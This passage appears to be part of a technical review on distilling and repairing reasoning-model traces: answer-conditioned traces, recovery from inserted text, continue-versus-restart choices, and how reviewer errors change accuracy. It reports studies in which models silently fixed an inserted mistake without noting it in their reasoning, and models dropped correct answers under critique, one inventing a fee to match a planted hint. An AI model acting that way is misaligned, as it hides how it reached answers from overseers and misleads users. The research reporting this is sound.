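All the reviewers with good results so far had some form of answer key, but showing a model the answer can also make what it writes worse. When a model failed a problem, STaR, the early method of training a model on its own successful traces, gave it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there. The new trace was almost certain to pass the answer check because it was written to reach that answer.

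In the multiples example, a model that knows the answer is 33 could write that the overlap must be 8, because 25 + 16 - 33 = 8. The numbers are correct, but the step requires already knowing the answer, so a student that learned it could not use it to solve a new problem.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of training on such traces. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for the same problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. The researchers kept only traces with the right final answer, for the 935 problems where both prompts had produced one. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set in the same way.

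| Test | Trained on traces written without the answer | Trained on traces written towards the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 68.3 | 58.8 |

The original model scored 95.2 on MATH-500, so training on the traces written without the answer had almost no effect, while training on those written towards the answer did serious harm. The traces written towards the answer were shorter, but their length did not cause the harm. When the researchers cut the traces written without the answer to the same lengths, the model trained on them still scored 95.0.

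The loss on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models from four families. Models lost more if seeing the answer made them more inclined to state it early in their reasoning. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science did not clearly fall, probably because these tests need little derivation.

Stating the answer early was a useful warning sign. Among the traces written towards the answer, 47% mentioned it in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of the others. A model trained only on the early-answer traces scored 64.2. When the researchers deleted the one line in each trace where the answer first appeared, about 1.4% of the text, and trained again, the score rose to 88.8.

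A further comparison tested whether being asked to reach the answer had an effect beyond seeing it. Every prompt included the answer, and only the instruction changed.

| Instruction given with the answer | Points lost on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at this answer | 16.2 |
| Derive the answer from scratch and state it only at the end | 4.3 |
| A neutral instruction, called "final-check" | 1.3 |
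| A neutral instruction, called "out-of-band" | 0.7 |

Most of the harm therefore came from the task, not from showing the answer. Wording may still matter, because *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore a visible answer can backfire by keeping its attention on that answer. Lee and colleagues' better instructions seem to have worked by giving the model something else to do.

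### How the two results fit together

InT's reviewer was far more useful when it was shown the solution, but Lee and colleagues' models wrote worse training data when they were shown the answer. The results probably differ because the models used the information for different jobs. InT's reviewer compares the trace with the solution, finds where the trace departs from a sound argument and writes one step. The worker still has to derive the answer without seeing it. Lee and colleagues' models had to write a whole argument that ended in the given answer, which they could do without deriving anything.

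Neither paper tests this inference. The comparison of instructions supports it, because showing the model the same answer did little harm when the task was different. But in that experiment the model always wrote complete traces. A direct test would have a reviewer correct a single step in each of a set of failed traces, once with the solution and once without it, then train a model on each set of corrections and compare the two models on new problems.

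Even a short correction may be unsafe. Deleting one line can undo most of the damage in Lee and colleagues' traces, so a reviewer who inserts one bad line can presumably do a lot of damage. InT's ban on the exact answer should help, but the Fibonacci example shows that a correction can comply with the ban and still reveal the result.

The two experiments also used different kinds of problems. Lee and colleagues used problems that the model could solve unaided, so a developer could train it on its own traces and keep the answer hidden. InT used problems for which no such traces existed. Lee and colleagues came closer to this case when they took the traces Qwen3-8B had written without the answer and, for the problems it had failed, added traces written with the answer. The trained model's score on MATH-500 fell from 95.2 to 91.2. Adding whole traces written towards the answer was worse than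 having no traces for those problems, so a developer should not assume that any repair is better than none.

Developers can give each model different information. InT, SPLICE and the system by Shen and colleagues show the reference solution to the reviewer and hide it from the worker, which writes the rest of the trace. This limits how much text a model writes while it can see the answer. For the final check, SPLICE also hides the worker's reasoning from the judge, so the judge has to assess the written solution without it.

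None of this protects against a wrong reference. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaced the correct answer shown to a teacher model with a random wrong one. The teacher ended on that wrong answer four to five times as often as one prepared for the task with learned prompts instead. A reviewer might likewise "correct" a sound step to match a faulty answer key, and the result would then pass the answer check, which uses the same key. This is a practical concern for hard questions, given the faulty official answers that Yeadon and colleagues found.

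## Continuing the reasoning after the review

After a reviewer corrects a step, a model still has to write the rest of the trace. In the multiples example, steps 1 and 2 are sound, and the reviewer has replaced step 3 with "multiples of 12, so there are 8". Either the worker or the reviewer can continue from there, or the developer can discard the trace and have the worker start again from the problem.

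The example has only one subtraction left, which any model could do, but a real trace may need thousands more tokens. Whichever model continues has to build on text it did not write. For the worker, this is the reviewer's correction, and for the reviewer, it is the worker's prefix, which is usually much longer. Developers mostly train reasoning models on traces that a single model wrote from beginning to end, so neither task much resembles their training. Starting again avoids this difficulty, but it discards the sound steps, and the worker may repeat its mistake.

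### Recovering from bad text and using good text

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested how well 15 open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, build on inserted text. They placed the text inside a model's reasoning as if the model had written it, let the model finish, and checked the final answer. In symbols, the model $M$ receives the question $q$, some of its own reasoning and the inserted text, and produces the remaining reasoning $r$ and an answer $a$:

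$$(r, a) \sim M(\cdot \mid q, [r_{\text{own}}, r_{\text{inserted}}]).$$

The recovery test measures whether a model can get past misleading text. The test interrupts the model's reasoning on a problem it can solve, at one of five points from the very start to 80% of the way through. It then inserts the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different problem, joined on with the words "Wait. Let me think". A model that carried on from the inserted text would answer the wrong question. The main comparison used 200 mathematics problems that every model had solved in eight out of eight attempts, so almost any failure was due to the insertion.

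The guidance test measures whether a model can use good reasoning from a stronger model. It covers problems that the tested model solved at most once in eight attempts. The researchers start the tested model's reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of the stronger model's trace. They leave out the tested model's own earlier text because it might already contain an error.

On average, the models recovered in 74.9% of the mathematics cases and 59.1% of the programming cases. The table shows some of the mathematics results.

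| Model | Average score on ordinary tests | Recovery, text inserted at the start | Recovery, text inserted after 20% | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 97.0 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 89.0 | 95.5 | 95.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 53.0 | 79.5 | 79.7 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 21.0 | 70.5 | 69.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 16.5 | 29.0 | 33.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 18.0 | 29.0 | 29.3 |

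AM-Thinking-32B was the best of the 15 models at solving problems alone and the second worst at recovering. Other strong models recovered much better, but skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee good recovery, so a developer choosing a model to continue other models' traces has to test it on that task.

Insertions at the start did the most damage. Models usually begin by restating the problem, and an insertion at the start removes the restatement. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original reasoning, R1-Qwen-32B's recovery from these insertions rose from 21.0% to 74.5%. The paragraph adds nothing to the question, but it seems to keep the model on the right problem. Keeping the opening in the prefix is therefore worthwhile when the first error comes early.

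These figures don't show how often a worker would recover from a bad correction, because the misleading text came from a different problem. A reviewer that wrongly changes the number of multiples of 6 from 16 to 17 is still writing about the right problem, so the worker has less reason to notice the error. But some bad corrections are harmless, whereas a worker that follows off-topic text to its end is certain to fail.

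Good guidance helped less than one might expect. Li and Goyal ran the guidance test on ten models, leaving out the top five because they had failed too few problems. On mathematics problems that all ten had failed, no model solved more than 9.2% with guidance. Some of these successes may be luck, because the test includes problems that a model had already solved once in eight attempts.

The rates were higher, between 19.7% and 35.0%, when each model was tested on its own failures, but many of the guiding texts already contained the answer. R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 43.0% of its problems when it received 80% of the stronger trace. Since 46.2% of those texts stated the right answer, the model must sometimes have read it and given a different one. In programming, the same model passed 60.8% of problems when it continued reasoning from the longest guiding texts and 66.0% when the researchers made it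 answer immediately.

The stronger models' unfamiliar wording was probably not the obstacle, because the models that received the same kind of guidance succeeded at least 98% of the time on problems they could already solve. But style can matter in other settings. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that changing the style partway through a model's reasoning can impair recovery even without a factual error. This is consistent with SPLICE's trouble with hints before a model rewrote them in the worker's voice.

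### What a partial trace gives another model

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, found much larger benefits from another model's text. Three stronger models wrote traces, and four weaker ones received them. With complete traces, the weaker models came, on average, within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger ones' accuracy on AIME problems. A complete trace normally includes the answer, so the weaker models could have just copied it.

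To separate copying from reasoning, the researchers cut each trace into ten parts and revealed them one at a time. At each point, the receiving model either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning first. The researchers recorded when the receiving model first answered correctly, counting only cases where the stronger model was also correct.

- On AIME, 94.5% of first successes under immediate answering came only once the trace had stated the answer. When the receivers could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point.
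- On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 64.4% of first successes under immediate answering came before the trace stated the answer. The receivers often knew enough to choose an option themselves.
- On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles with many-part answers, receivers that answered immediately had seen 82.8% of the parts, on average, when they first got the whole answer right. Receivers that continued reasoning had seen only 37.7%.

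A partial mathematical trace can therefore help a weaker model before the trace reveals the answer. The AIME result is consistent with the low ceiling in the guidance test because the AIME problems were easier for the receivers. Cheng and colleagues took a majority vote over five attempts, so a receiver could count as failing a problem without help even if it sometimes solved it. Their measure also counts the first success at any cut point, even if the receiver failed again with a longer prefix. The receiver therefore has several chances to succeed by luck, which can make a prefix seem to help earlier than it does.

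They also classified how the prefix helped in 494 AIME cases where it had turned a failure into a success before the answer appeared. In 235 cases the prefix mainly set up an approach, and in 234 it contained concrete progress, such as a derived equation. A language model assigned these labels, and people agreed with it on 42 of 50. In the multiples example, the plan to add the two counts and subtract the overlap is an approach, while "there are 25 multiples of 4" is concrete progress. Both can be worth keeping after a later step fails.

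Agreement among several receivers can also show when a prefix is long enough. On AIME, when the stronger model stopped after four receivers gave the same answer at two consecutive cut points, it used 73.7% of its reasoning and lost 0.7 points of accuracy. Stopping at the first agreement used only 59.5% but lost 3.3 points. These figures exclude the computation needed to run the receivers, and models that share weaknesses can agree on a wrong answer.

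### Continuing from a flawed prefix

A reviewer that marks the first error too late leaves the error in the prefix. In *SCOPE*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a stronger model continues from such a prefix. A 1.5-billion-parameter student attempted 2,000 mathematics problems four times each. The researchers kept the wrong traces, cut them at four points, and had a 7-billion-parameter teacher finish each one four times.

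They also recorded how surprising each wrong trace was to the teacher. If the teacher assigns probability $P_T(y_t)$ to each token $y_t$, given everything before it, the trace's perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P_T(y_t)\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. A trace in which every token had a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The researchers sorted the traces by perplexity into four equal groups.

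| Share of the wrong trace kept | Teacher's success, least surprising quarter | Teacher's success, most surprising quarter | Average of all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.9% | 45.4% | 56.0% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 49.8% |
| 60% | 44.8% | 34.5% | 40.9% |
| 80% | 35.8% | 28.6% | 33.1% |

The teacher reached the right answer less often when it had to accept a longer prefix of the student's wrong trace. The prefixes ended at fixed fractions of the trace's length, not at the first error, so many of the shorter ones may have been correct. The comparison also covers only prefixes of different lengths, so it cannot show whether the teacher would have done better by ignoring the student's work.

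Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and might help a developer decide which prefixes to discard. Some of the traces with the highest perplexity were obviously broken, with thousands of repeated digits or the same paragraph repeated several times. But perplexity may partly reflect the difficulty of the problem, and Zheng, Ma and colleagues calculated it over the whole wrong trace, including the part after the cut. A developer would need to test it on the prefix alone before using it this way.

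A model also has trouble continuing from its own flawed reasoning. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 131 problems that it sometimes solved. Its accuracy was 50.3% when it was given only the problem, 38.3% when it continued from the first 30% of one of its wrong traces, and 70.3% when it continued from the first 30% of a right one.

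### Training a model to recover

A model's ability to recover depends partly on its training. Li and Goyal fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on traces from three teachers, AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, using only traces with correct answers. The students did about equally well on ordinary problems and on the guidance test. But the students of AM-Thinking-32B, the teacher with poor recovery, were significantly worse at recovering than the others.

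Filtering for correct answers therefore doesn't remove this weakness. Li and Goyal conclude that it comes from the teacher's style of reasoning. Some teachers' traces may contain fewer examples of noticing a mistake and turning back, though the experiment did not isolate the features responsible. Further training with reinforcement learning raised these students' recovery by 15.3% to 28.9% and closed the gap. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning helped because it exposes the model to failed attempts and rewards it for recovering from them.

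Kim and colleagues directly trained a model to recover from wrong reasoning, using a method they call failure-prefix conditioning. They chose problems the model almost always solved, took one of its rare wrong traces for each, and kept a prefix from which it succeeded about half the time. Reinforcement learning then started from that prefix instead of the problem.

The aim was to make easy problems more useful for training. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when they all succeed. If the success rate is $p$, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 0.22 at a success rate of 95% and 0.5 at 50%. Starting the model from a bad prefix makes an easy problem informative by lowering its success rate. Training with these prefixes raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 40.6% to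 44.5%, while training on the same problems without them raised it only to 40.7%.

The method also changed how the model treated text that it had to continue.

| Training | From the problem alone | After 30% of a wrong trace | After 30% of a right trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Same easy problems, no prefixes | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
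| Failed prefixes, chosen for about 50% success | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Failed prefixes, always half of the wrong trace | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

Training on new problems made the model more accurate but no better at recovering, so the improvement came specifically from the failed prefixes. The cost was that the model made less use of good prefixes. Kim and colleagues call this trade-off mild, but it matters for review, where the reviewer is supposed to supply a sound prefix. If $s$ is the share of prefixes that come from right traces, the original model and the first failed-prefix model do equally well when

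$$38.3 + 32.0s = 46.9 + 18.6s,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.64$. With a more reliable supply of prefixes than that, the original model would do better. The exact figure applies only to this small model and these 131 problems, but it suggests that a worker paired with an accurate reviewer needs less of this training than one paired with a poor reviewer.

### Right answers after an uncorrected error

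A model can also reach the right answer without correcting an error in its reasoning. Reasoning models usually write their reasoning first and then a separate response to the user. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started a model's reasoning with a few lines by GPT-5 that ended in an arithmetic mistake, then let the model continue.

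In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text gives 3 + 4 as 6. The model used this sum, calculated that 10 eggs were left, and ended its reasoning with an answer of $20. In its response, it then gave 3 + 4 as 7 and reached the correct answer, $18, without mentioning the change.

Three DeepSeek-R1 models did this in 55% to 78% of grade-school problems and 41% to 59% of harder ones. On the grade-school problems, they corrected the mistake openly in their reasoning less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly more often, in 42.7% of the grade-school problems and 81.9% of the harder ones.

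Phan and colleagues attribute the silent corrections to a hidden ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that the model redoes the calculation as it writes the response. To test this, they removed the question, so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from. The two larger R1 models still answered 62% and 67% of the grade-school problems correctly. But in the duck problem, for example, the faulty reasoning still contains the 16, the 3, the 4 and the $2, so a model could redo the calculation from those. Memory of published answers is a less likely explanation, because the effect persisted on rewritten problems with new numbers.

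Another experiment gives better evidence that the models have some internal sign of the error. The researchers compared the models' internal activations with and without an inserted mistake, and added the average difference to the activations while the models looked for errors in ProcessBench. This raised the share of errors they found by about 5%, and subtracting the difference lowered it. Adding the difference also produced more false alarms in a few settings, so it may partly make a model more likely to report errors in general.

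Silent correction was rare when no errors were inserted. At most 1.9% of ordinary traces reached a right answer after wrong reasoning. But most ordinary reasoning was correct, so a fairer comparison counts only the traces with wrong reasoning. On grade-school problems, the published rates imply that 5% to 11% of those traces still reached a right answer, far below the rates for inserted errors in the R1 models. A model can easily correct an inserted slip in simple addition, but its own mistakes often reflect something it cannot do.

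The written reasoning is therefore an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. Someone who read only the reasoning about the ducks would expect $20. A correct answer after a continuation doesn't prove that the prefix was sound or that the worker used the correction, so a developer who plans to train on the continued trace has to review all of it again.

Checking only the final answer can also miss the benefit of a correction. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), models searched for a path through a graph and had to record whether each point was new or already visited. The researchers took 767 traces in which this was recorded wrongly and had the model continue from just before the mistake. Without help, 87.1% of the continuations found a right path, and help changed this by less than a percentage point. But the share that also had valid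 reasoning rose from 16.5% to 44.5% when the model was told only whether the point was new, and to 45.4% when it was given the full correct step.

### When to continue and when to restart

Suppose that a model succeeds with probability $V$ from a given prefix and $V_0$ from the problem alone. A developer can estimate both by sampling a few attempts. If a continuation takes $c$ tokens and a fresh attempt takes $c_0$, continuing yields more correct answers for the same computation when

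$$\frac{V}{c} > \frac{V_0}{c_0}.$$

For instance, a fresh attempt might succeed 40% of the time and take 10,000 tokens, while a continuation succeeds 30% of the time and takes 5,000. A million tokens would then produce about 40 correct answers from fresh attempts or 60 from continuations. The 60 traces would share an opening, though, so they would make a less varied training set, and any flaw in that opening would appear in all of them.

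$V$ can change abruptly along a trace. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cuts failed Qwen3-4B traces on AIME 2026 at ten points each and samples 16 continuations from each cut. In the published examples, the success rate is high for early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers an explanation: a model that commits to a wrong assumption tends to defend it in its later reasoning. In one geometry problem, the model wrongly assumed that the corners of a shape lay on a circle. It reached the right answer after the researchers cut the trace before that assumption and had the model derive the configuration again.

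When the location of the first error is uncertain, it is safer to cut the reasoning too early than too late, because a late cut leaves the error in place, while an early one removes only a few sound steps that the model can write again. Reviewers that flag the consequences of a mistake instead of its source will often cut too late. If the error comes near the beginning, restarting loses very little.

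Help may also work better on a fresh attempt. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) reports on proofs that models had failed to complete after long attempts. When Muse Spark 1.2 received an outline of the proof at the start of a new attempt, it solved 34 of 71 cases. It solved 17 when the outline came after its failed reasoning, and 1 with no outline. An Opus model solved 20 with the outline at either point and 3 without it. For some models, a failed attempt makes even good advice less effective, so a developer has to measure this for each worker.

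*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a compromise between keeping a failed attempt and forgetting it. The system returns to an earlier point, deletes the failed branch, and can insert a short note on why it failed. In the multiples example, the note might be "24 is not the smallest number divisible by both". The worker would then be less likely to repeat the mistake and would not have to read the reasoning that led to it.

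Continuing makes most sense when the reviewer can reliably locate the first error and a lot of sound work comes before it. It is usually better for the worker to continue if the reviewer has seen the answer, or if the developer wants traces in the worker's own style. If the rest of the problem is too hard for the worker, a stronger model that hasn't seen the answer can take over, preferably from an early point in the reasoning.

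On very hard problems, continuing from the right place may help little by itself, as in the main InT experiment. A developer without a reference solution to guide the correction can try fresh attempts or a stronger model. If neither succeeds, the developer may have to leave the problem out of the training set.

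## How review errors reach the final answer

A reviewer's mistake affects the final answer only if it changes what follows in the trace. In the multiples example, the first error is in step 3, where the worker put the overlap at 4 instead of 8. The table shows the results of different reviews, assuming the model that continues the trace accepts every change and makes no new mistakes.

| What the reviewer does | Last step | Answer |
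|---|---|---|
| Passes every step | 25 + 16 - 4 | 37 |
| Corrects step 3 | 25 + 16 - 8 | 33 |
| Corrects step 3 but also changes the 16 in step 2 to 17 | 25 + 17 - 8 | 34 |
| Misses step 3 and changes the 16 to 17 | 25 + 17 - 4 | 38 |

In the third row, the reviewer finds and fixes the real error, but its false alarm about step 2 still makes the answer wrong.

A false alarm does not always change the worker's answer. If the reviewer only questions the 16, the worker may check that 6 × 16 is 96 and 6 × 17 is 102, and keep its count. The damage therefore depends on how often the reviewer flags correct traces and how often the worker then abandons a correct answer.

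### Accuracy after review

These effects add up to a simple formula. "Right" here refers only to the final answer, and traces that the reviewer doesn't flag keep their original answers. Let

- $A$ be the share of traces that are right before review,
- $r$ the share of wrong traces that the reviewer flags,
- $f$ the share of those flagged wrong traces that the worker repairs,
- $q$ the share of right traces that the reviewer flags, and
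- $b$ the share of those flagged right traces that the worker breaks.

Wrong traces make up $1-A$ of the total, so repairs add $(1-A)rf$ to the accuracy. Right traces make up $A$, so broken answers subtract $Aqb$. The accuracy after review is

$$A' = A + (1-A)rf - Aqb.$$

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the same equation, with $rf$ as a single correction rate and $qb$ as a single corruption rate. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) has an earlier version of this split. The equation is true by definition, so it holds exactly for the data used to calculate the rates, but it is less reliable for predicting the results of another review.

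### The retry experiment

Wang and colleagues measured all of these quantities on the 1,920 AIME 2026 traces discussed earlier, of which 80.0% had the right answer. The jury flagged 372 of the 384 wrong traces and 505 of the 1,536 right ones, and the worker then retried the problem for each of these 877 traces. Its prompt contained its earlier trace, the jury's findings and an instruction to solve the problem from scratch. A "repair" in this experiment is therefore a new attempt that reaches the right answer, rather than a corrected step with a continuation.

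The worker made one retry with the jury's explanations and severity ratings and another with only the numbers of the flagged steps.

| Result | Full findings | Step numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired, of 372 | 181 | 146 |
| Right answers broken, of 505 | 18 | 27 |
| Accuracy on the flagged traces | 76.2% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy on all 1,920 traces | 88.5% | 86.2% |

With the full findings, the formula gives

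$$0.800 + 0.200 \times 0.969 \times 0.487 - 0.800 \times 0.329 \times 0.036 \approx 0.885.$$

After the retry, 221 answers were still wrong. Of these, 191 were wrong answers that the jury had flagged but the worker failed to repair, 12 were wrong answers that the jury had missed, and 18 were right answers that the worker had changed to wrong ones. A more sensitive reviewer could have helped very little on this set, because most of the remaining errors were failed repairs. The jury also flagged 505 right traces, but this did little damage because the worker kept the right answer in 487 of them.

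The explanations seem to have helped. In 78 cases the worker was right only with the full findings, and in 34 it was right only with the step numbers. When Wang and colleagues compared results by problem, the full findings did better on 15 problems, worse on one and the same on 13. But 49 of the retries with step numbers ended without a readable answer, compared with 27 with full findings, all of which counted as wrong. If the 22 extra unreadable answers would otherwise have been right, they would account for half of the 44-answer gap. The worker may also have copied some corrected values from the explanations instead of finding its mistakes.

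Retrying less often saved computation but produced a smaller accuracy gain. Sending only traces with a "fatal" defect back to the worker cut retries from 877 to 338 and brought overall accuracy to 85.3%.

### What a plain second attempt might have done

Wang and colleagues did not test a plain retry, in which the worker would see only the problem. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come simply from trying again.

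A plain retry of all 1,920 traces would gain nothing on average, since new attempts under the same settings would again be right about 80% of the time. Retrying only the traces the jury flags can raise accuracy, even without giving the worker the jury's criticism. For example, the worker might solve a problem half the time, with five right and five wrong traces. If the jury flags all five wrong traces and one right one, six plain retries should produce about three right answers. Together with the four right traces that the jury left alone, that makes about seven right answers instead of five.

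The rise from 80.0% to 88.5% therefore measures the combined effect of the jury's selection and feedback. The comparison between full findings and step numbers is more informative about the feedback, because the worker had the same second chance in both conditions. Neither result shows whether a worker does better with the jury's findings and its own old trace than it does starting from scratch.

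A model can often solve a problem it failed by simply trying again, without reviewing its old solution. *Beyond Correctness* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B up to four more attempts at each of a set of problems it had failed. In the first two attempts the model saw only the problem, and in the last two it also saw its old solution and looked for errors in it. Of the problems it eventually solved, it solved 73% in the plain attempts and 27% in the attempts with the old solution. A developer who credits every recovery to the review will therefore probably overestimate the reviewer. The result doesn't show which kind of attempt is better, because the plain attempts came first and could solve the easier problems.

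### When review starts to do harm

As the worker improves, there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to break. Review stops helping when the gain equals the loss, or $(1-A)rf = Aqb$. Solving for $A$ gives the break-even accuracy:

$$A^* = \frac{rf}{rf+qb}.$$

In the retry with full findings, the worker repaired 181 of the 384 wrong answers, so $rf$ is 0.471. It broke 18 of the 1,536 right ones, so $qb$ is 0.0117. The break-even accuracy is then about 97.6%. At that accuracy, 24 of 1,000 traces would be wrong, and the worker would repair about 11 of them and break about 11 of the 976 right ones. In the retry with step numbers only, the break-even accuracy is about 95.6%.

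These two figures are calculated. Nobody has run this jury on a worker that is right 97.6% of the time, and the rates would probably be different for such a worker. Zhou and colleagues found that reviewers catch a smaller share of a strong worker's mistakes. Those mistakes may also be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, which a model can often fix by checking again. For a stronger DeepSeek model, the share was 22%, and more of its errors were in how it set up the problem. If the repair rate $rf$ halved and nothing else changed, the break-even accuracy would fall to 95.3%.

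The harm rate could also fall. A worker might be more accurate because the problems are easier, and reviewers raise fewer false alarms on easy problems. If $rf$ and $qb$ both halved, the break-even accuracy would not change, because it depends only on their ratio.

Reitich tested how well such rates predict accuracy when the mix of problems changes. In one experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems again after reading another model's solution. Rates from one sample predicted accuracy on a similar sample to within 0.8 percentage points on average. When the test set contained only one level of complexity, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to about 3.8 points, which is a reason to measure the rates separately for easy and hard problems where possible.

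In the same experiment, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of 500 problems by itself. After reading solutions by Mistral, a weaker model at this task, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. These rates imply a break-even accuracy of only 59%, well below Llama's starting accuracy. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after it read Llama's solutions. Neither model was asked to criticise anything, but a reviewer that solves the problem badly and passes on its solution could do similar damage.

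### Repeating the review

A developer might hope to improve the result by reviewing the new answers again. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens if the repair and harm rates are the same in every round. Accuracy moves towards a fixed level, which is the same quantity as the break-even accuracy above. After $t$ rounds it is

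$$A_t = A^* - (1 - rf - qb)^t\,(A^* - A_0),$$

where $A_0$ is the accuracy at the start. A worker that starts below $A^*$ improves, and one that starts above it gets worse.

At the jury's rates, accuracy would rise from 80.0% to 88.5%, 92.9% and 95.1% over three rounds. This is almost certainly too optimistic, because the first round fixes the easiest mistakes and leaves the harder ones. Yang and colleagues found that their curve fitted five rounds of self-correction well, but they tested older models and only asked each question again. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, became less accurate than it was without repetition as it kept refining its own solutions, while a majority vote over fresh solutions kept improving. The old errors in its context seem to have led it to repeat the same mistakes.

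### Talking a model out of a right answer

The worker in the jury experiment rarely gave up a right answer, but models in other experiments did so much more often. In 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 grade-school problems correctly but had only 183 right after reviewing its own answers. Reitich points out that the totals don't show how many answers changed. GPT-4 had only 9 wrong answers to correct, so it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. When GPT-4 revised only answers that the researchers knew to be wrong, it corrected 4 and lost no right answers.

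Criticism from another model can have the same effect. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, used an auditor that never saw the correct answer and checked only whether the steps supported the conclusion. They tested five models on 1,000 questions about cause and effect, each with a trap such as a hidden common cause. Under the most demanding version of the audit, the models abandoned between 21% and 32% of their correct answers. They also failed to correct about half of the errors the auditor detected.

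The audit's overall effect depended on the starting accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B answered 40.7% of the questions correctly before the audit and gained 9.7 points. GPT-4o started at 51.8% and lost 2.2 points. The published rates imply that GPT-4o corrected about 19% of its wrong answers and made 22% of its right ones wrong. At those rates, the audit would raise its accuracy only if it started below about 47%.

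The models in *RAudit* changed right answers to wrong ones 2.1% of the time in mathematics and 30.1% of the time on causal questions. A worker can redo a calculation to check a criticism, but criticism of a causal argument is harder to check. The low harm rate in the jury experiment may therefore not apply to law, medicine or other subjects where the worker can't check criticism quickly.

The auditor's tone also mattered, but its effect varied. On the causal questions, an authoritative tone made GPT-3.5 abandon 14.8 percentage points more of its right answers than a polite one did, without correcting any more of its wrong ones. In mathematics, a firm tone worked better. The researchers had planted a wrong hint in each problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 95.4% of the time before the audit, 94.4% after a polite one and 98.0% after a firm one. Tone may not fully explain this difference,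 because in one published example the polite auditor also repeated the wrong hint and suggested that the model had missed a setup fee. The model had correctly calculated $9,500, but it then added an invented fee to reach the hinted $11,403.

### What the reviewer should avoid saying

In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) ran another experiment that separated the criticism from the claim that the answer was wrong. They tested about 49 right answers in each condition.

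| What the reviewer told the model | GPT-4 Turbo: right answers lost | GPT-5.2: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was incorrect, with no explanation | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| A critique of the causal reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| The same kind of critique, plus the claim that the answer was incorrect | 10.2% | 27.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo repaired 55.9% of its wrong answers when given only the critique, and 84.7% when the reviewer also said the answer was incorrect. GPT-5.2 repaired more than 90% either way. One of the prompts suggests that the questions have yes-or-no answers. If so, GPT-4 Turbo's higher repair rate is less impressive, because calling an answer incorrect reveals the right one.

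The samples are small, and no losses in 49 cases is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 6%. The GPT-5.2 results need extra caution because the model failed about 50 of the 1,360 test cases in February 2026 and nearly all of them in April, under the same prompt and scoring. Chang and Geng suspect that the provider changed something, and they compare results only within a run.

*Beyond Correctness* takes the same precaution. Its audit prompt never tells the model that the earlier solution is wrong, even though the researchers knew it was, because they feared that saying so would cause unnecessary changes. They did not test an alternative wording. The retry prompt in the jury experiment is less neutral, since it tells the worker that a review "flagged issues" at particular steps, but it doesn't say that the final answer is wrong.

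Careful wording cannot remove the risk completely. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests, the model broke 28, and it broke 100 when it also received material written by another model. When possible, a developer should keep both the original and revised answers so that a later check can choose between them.

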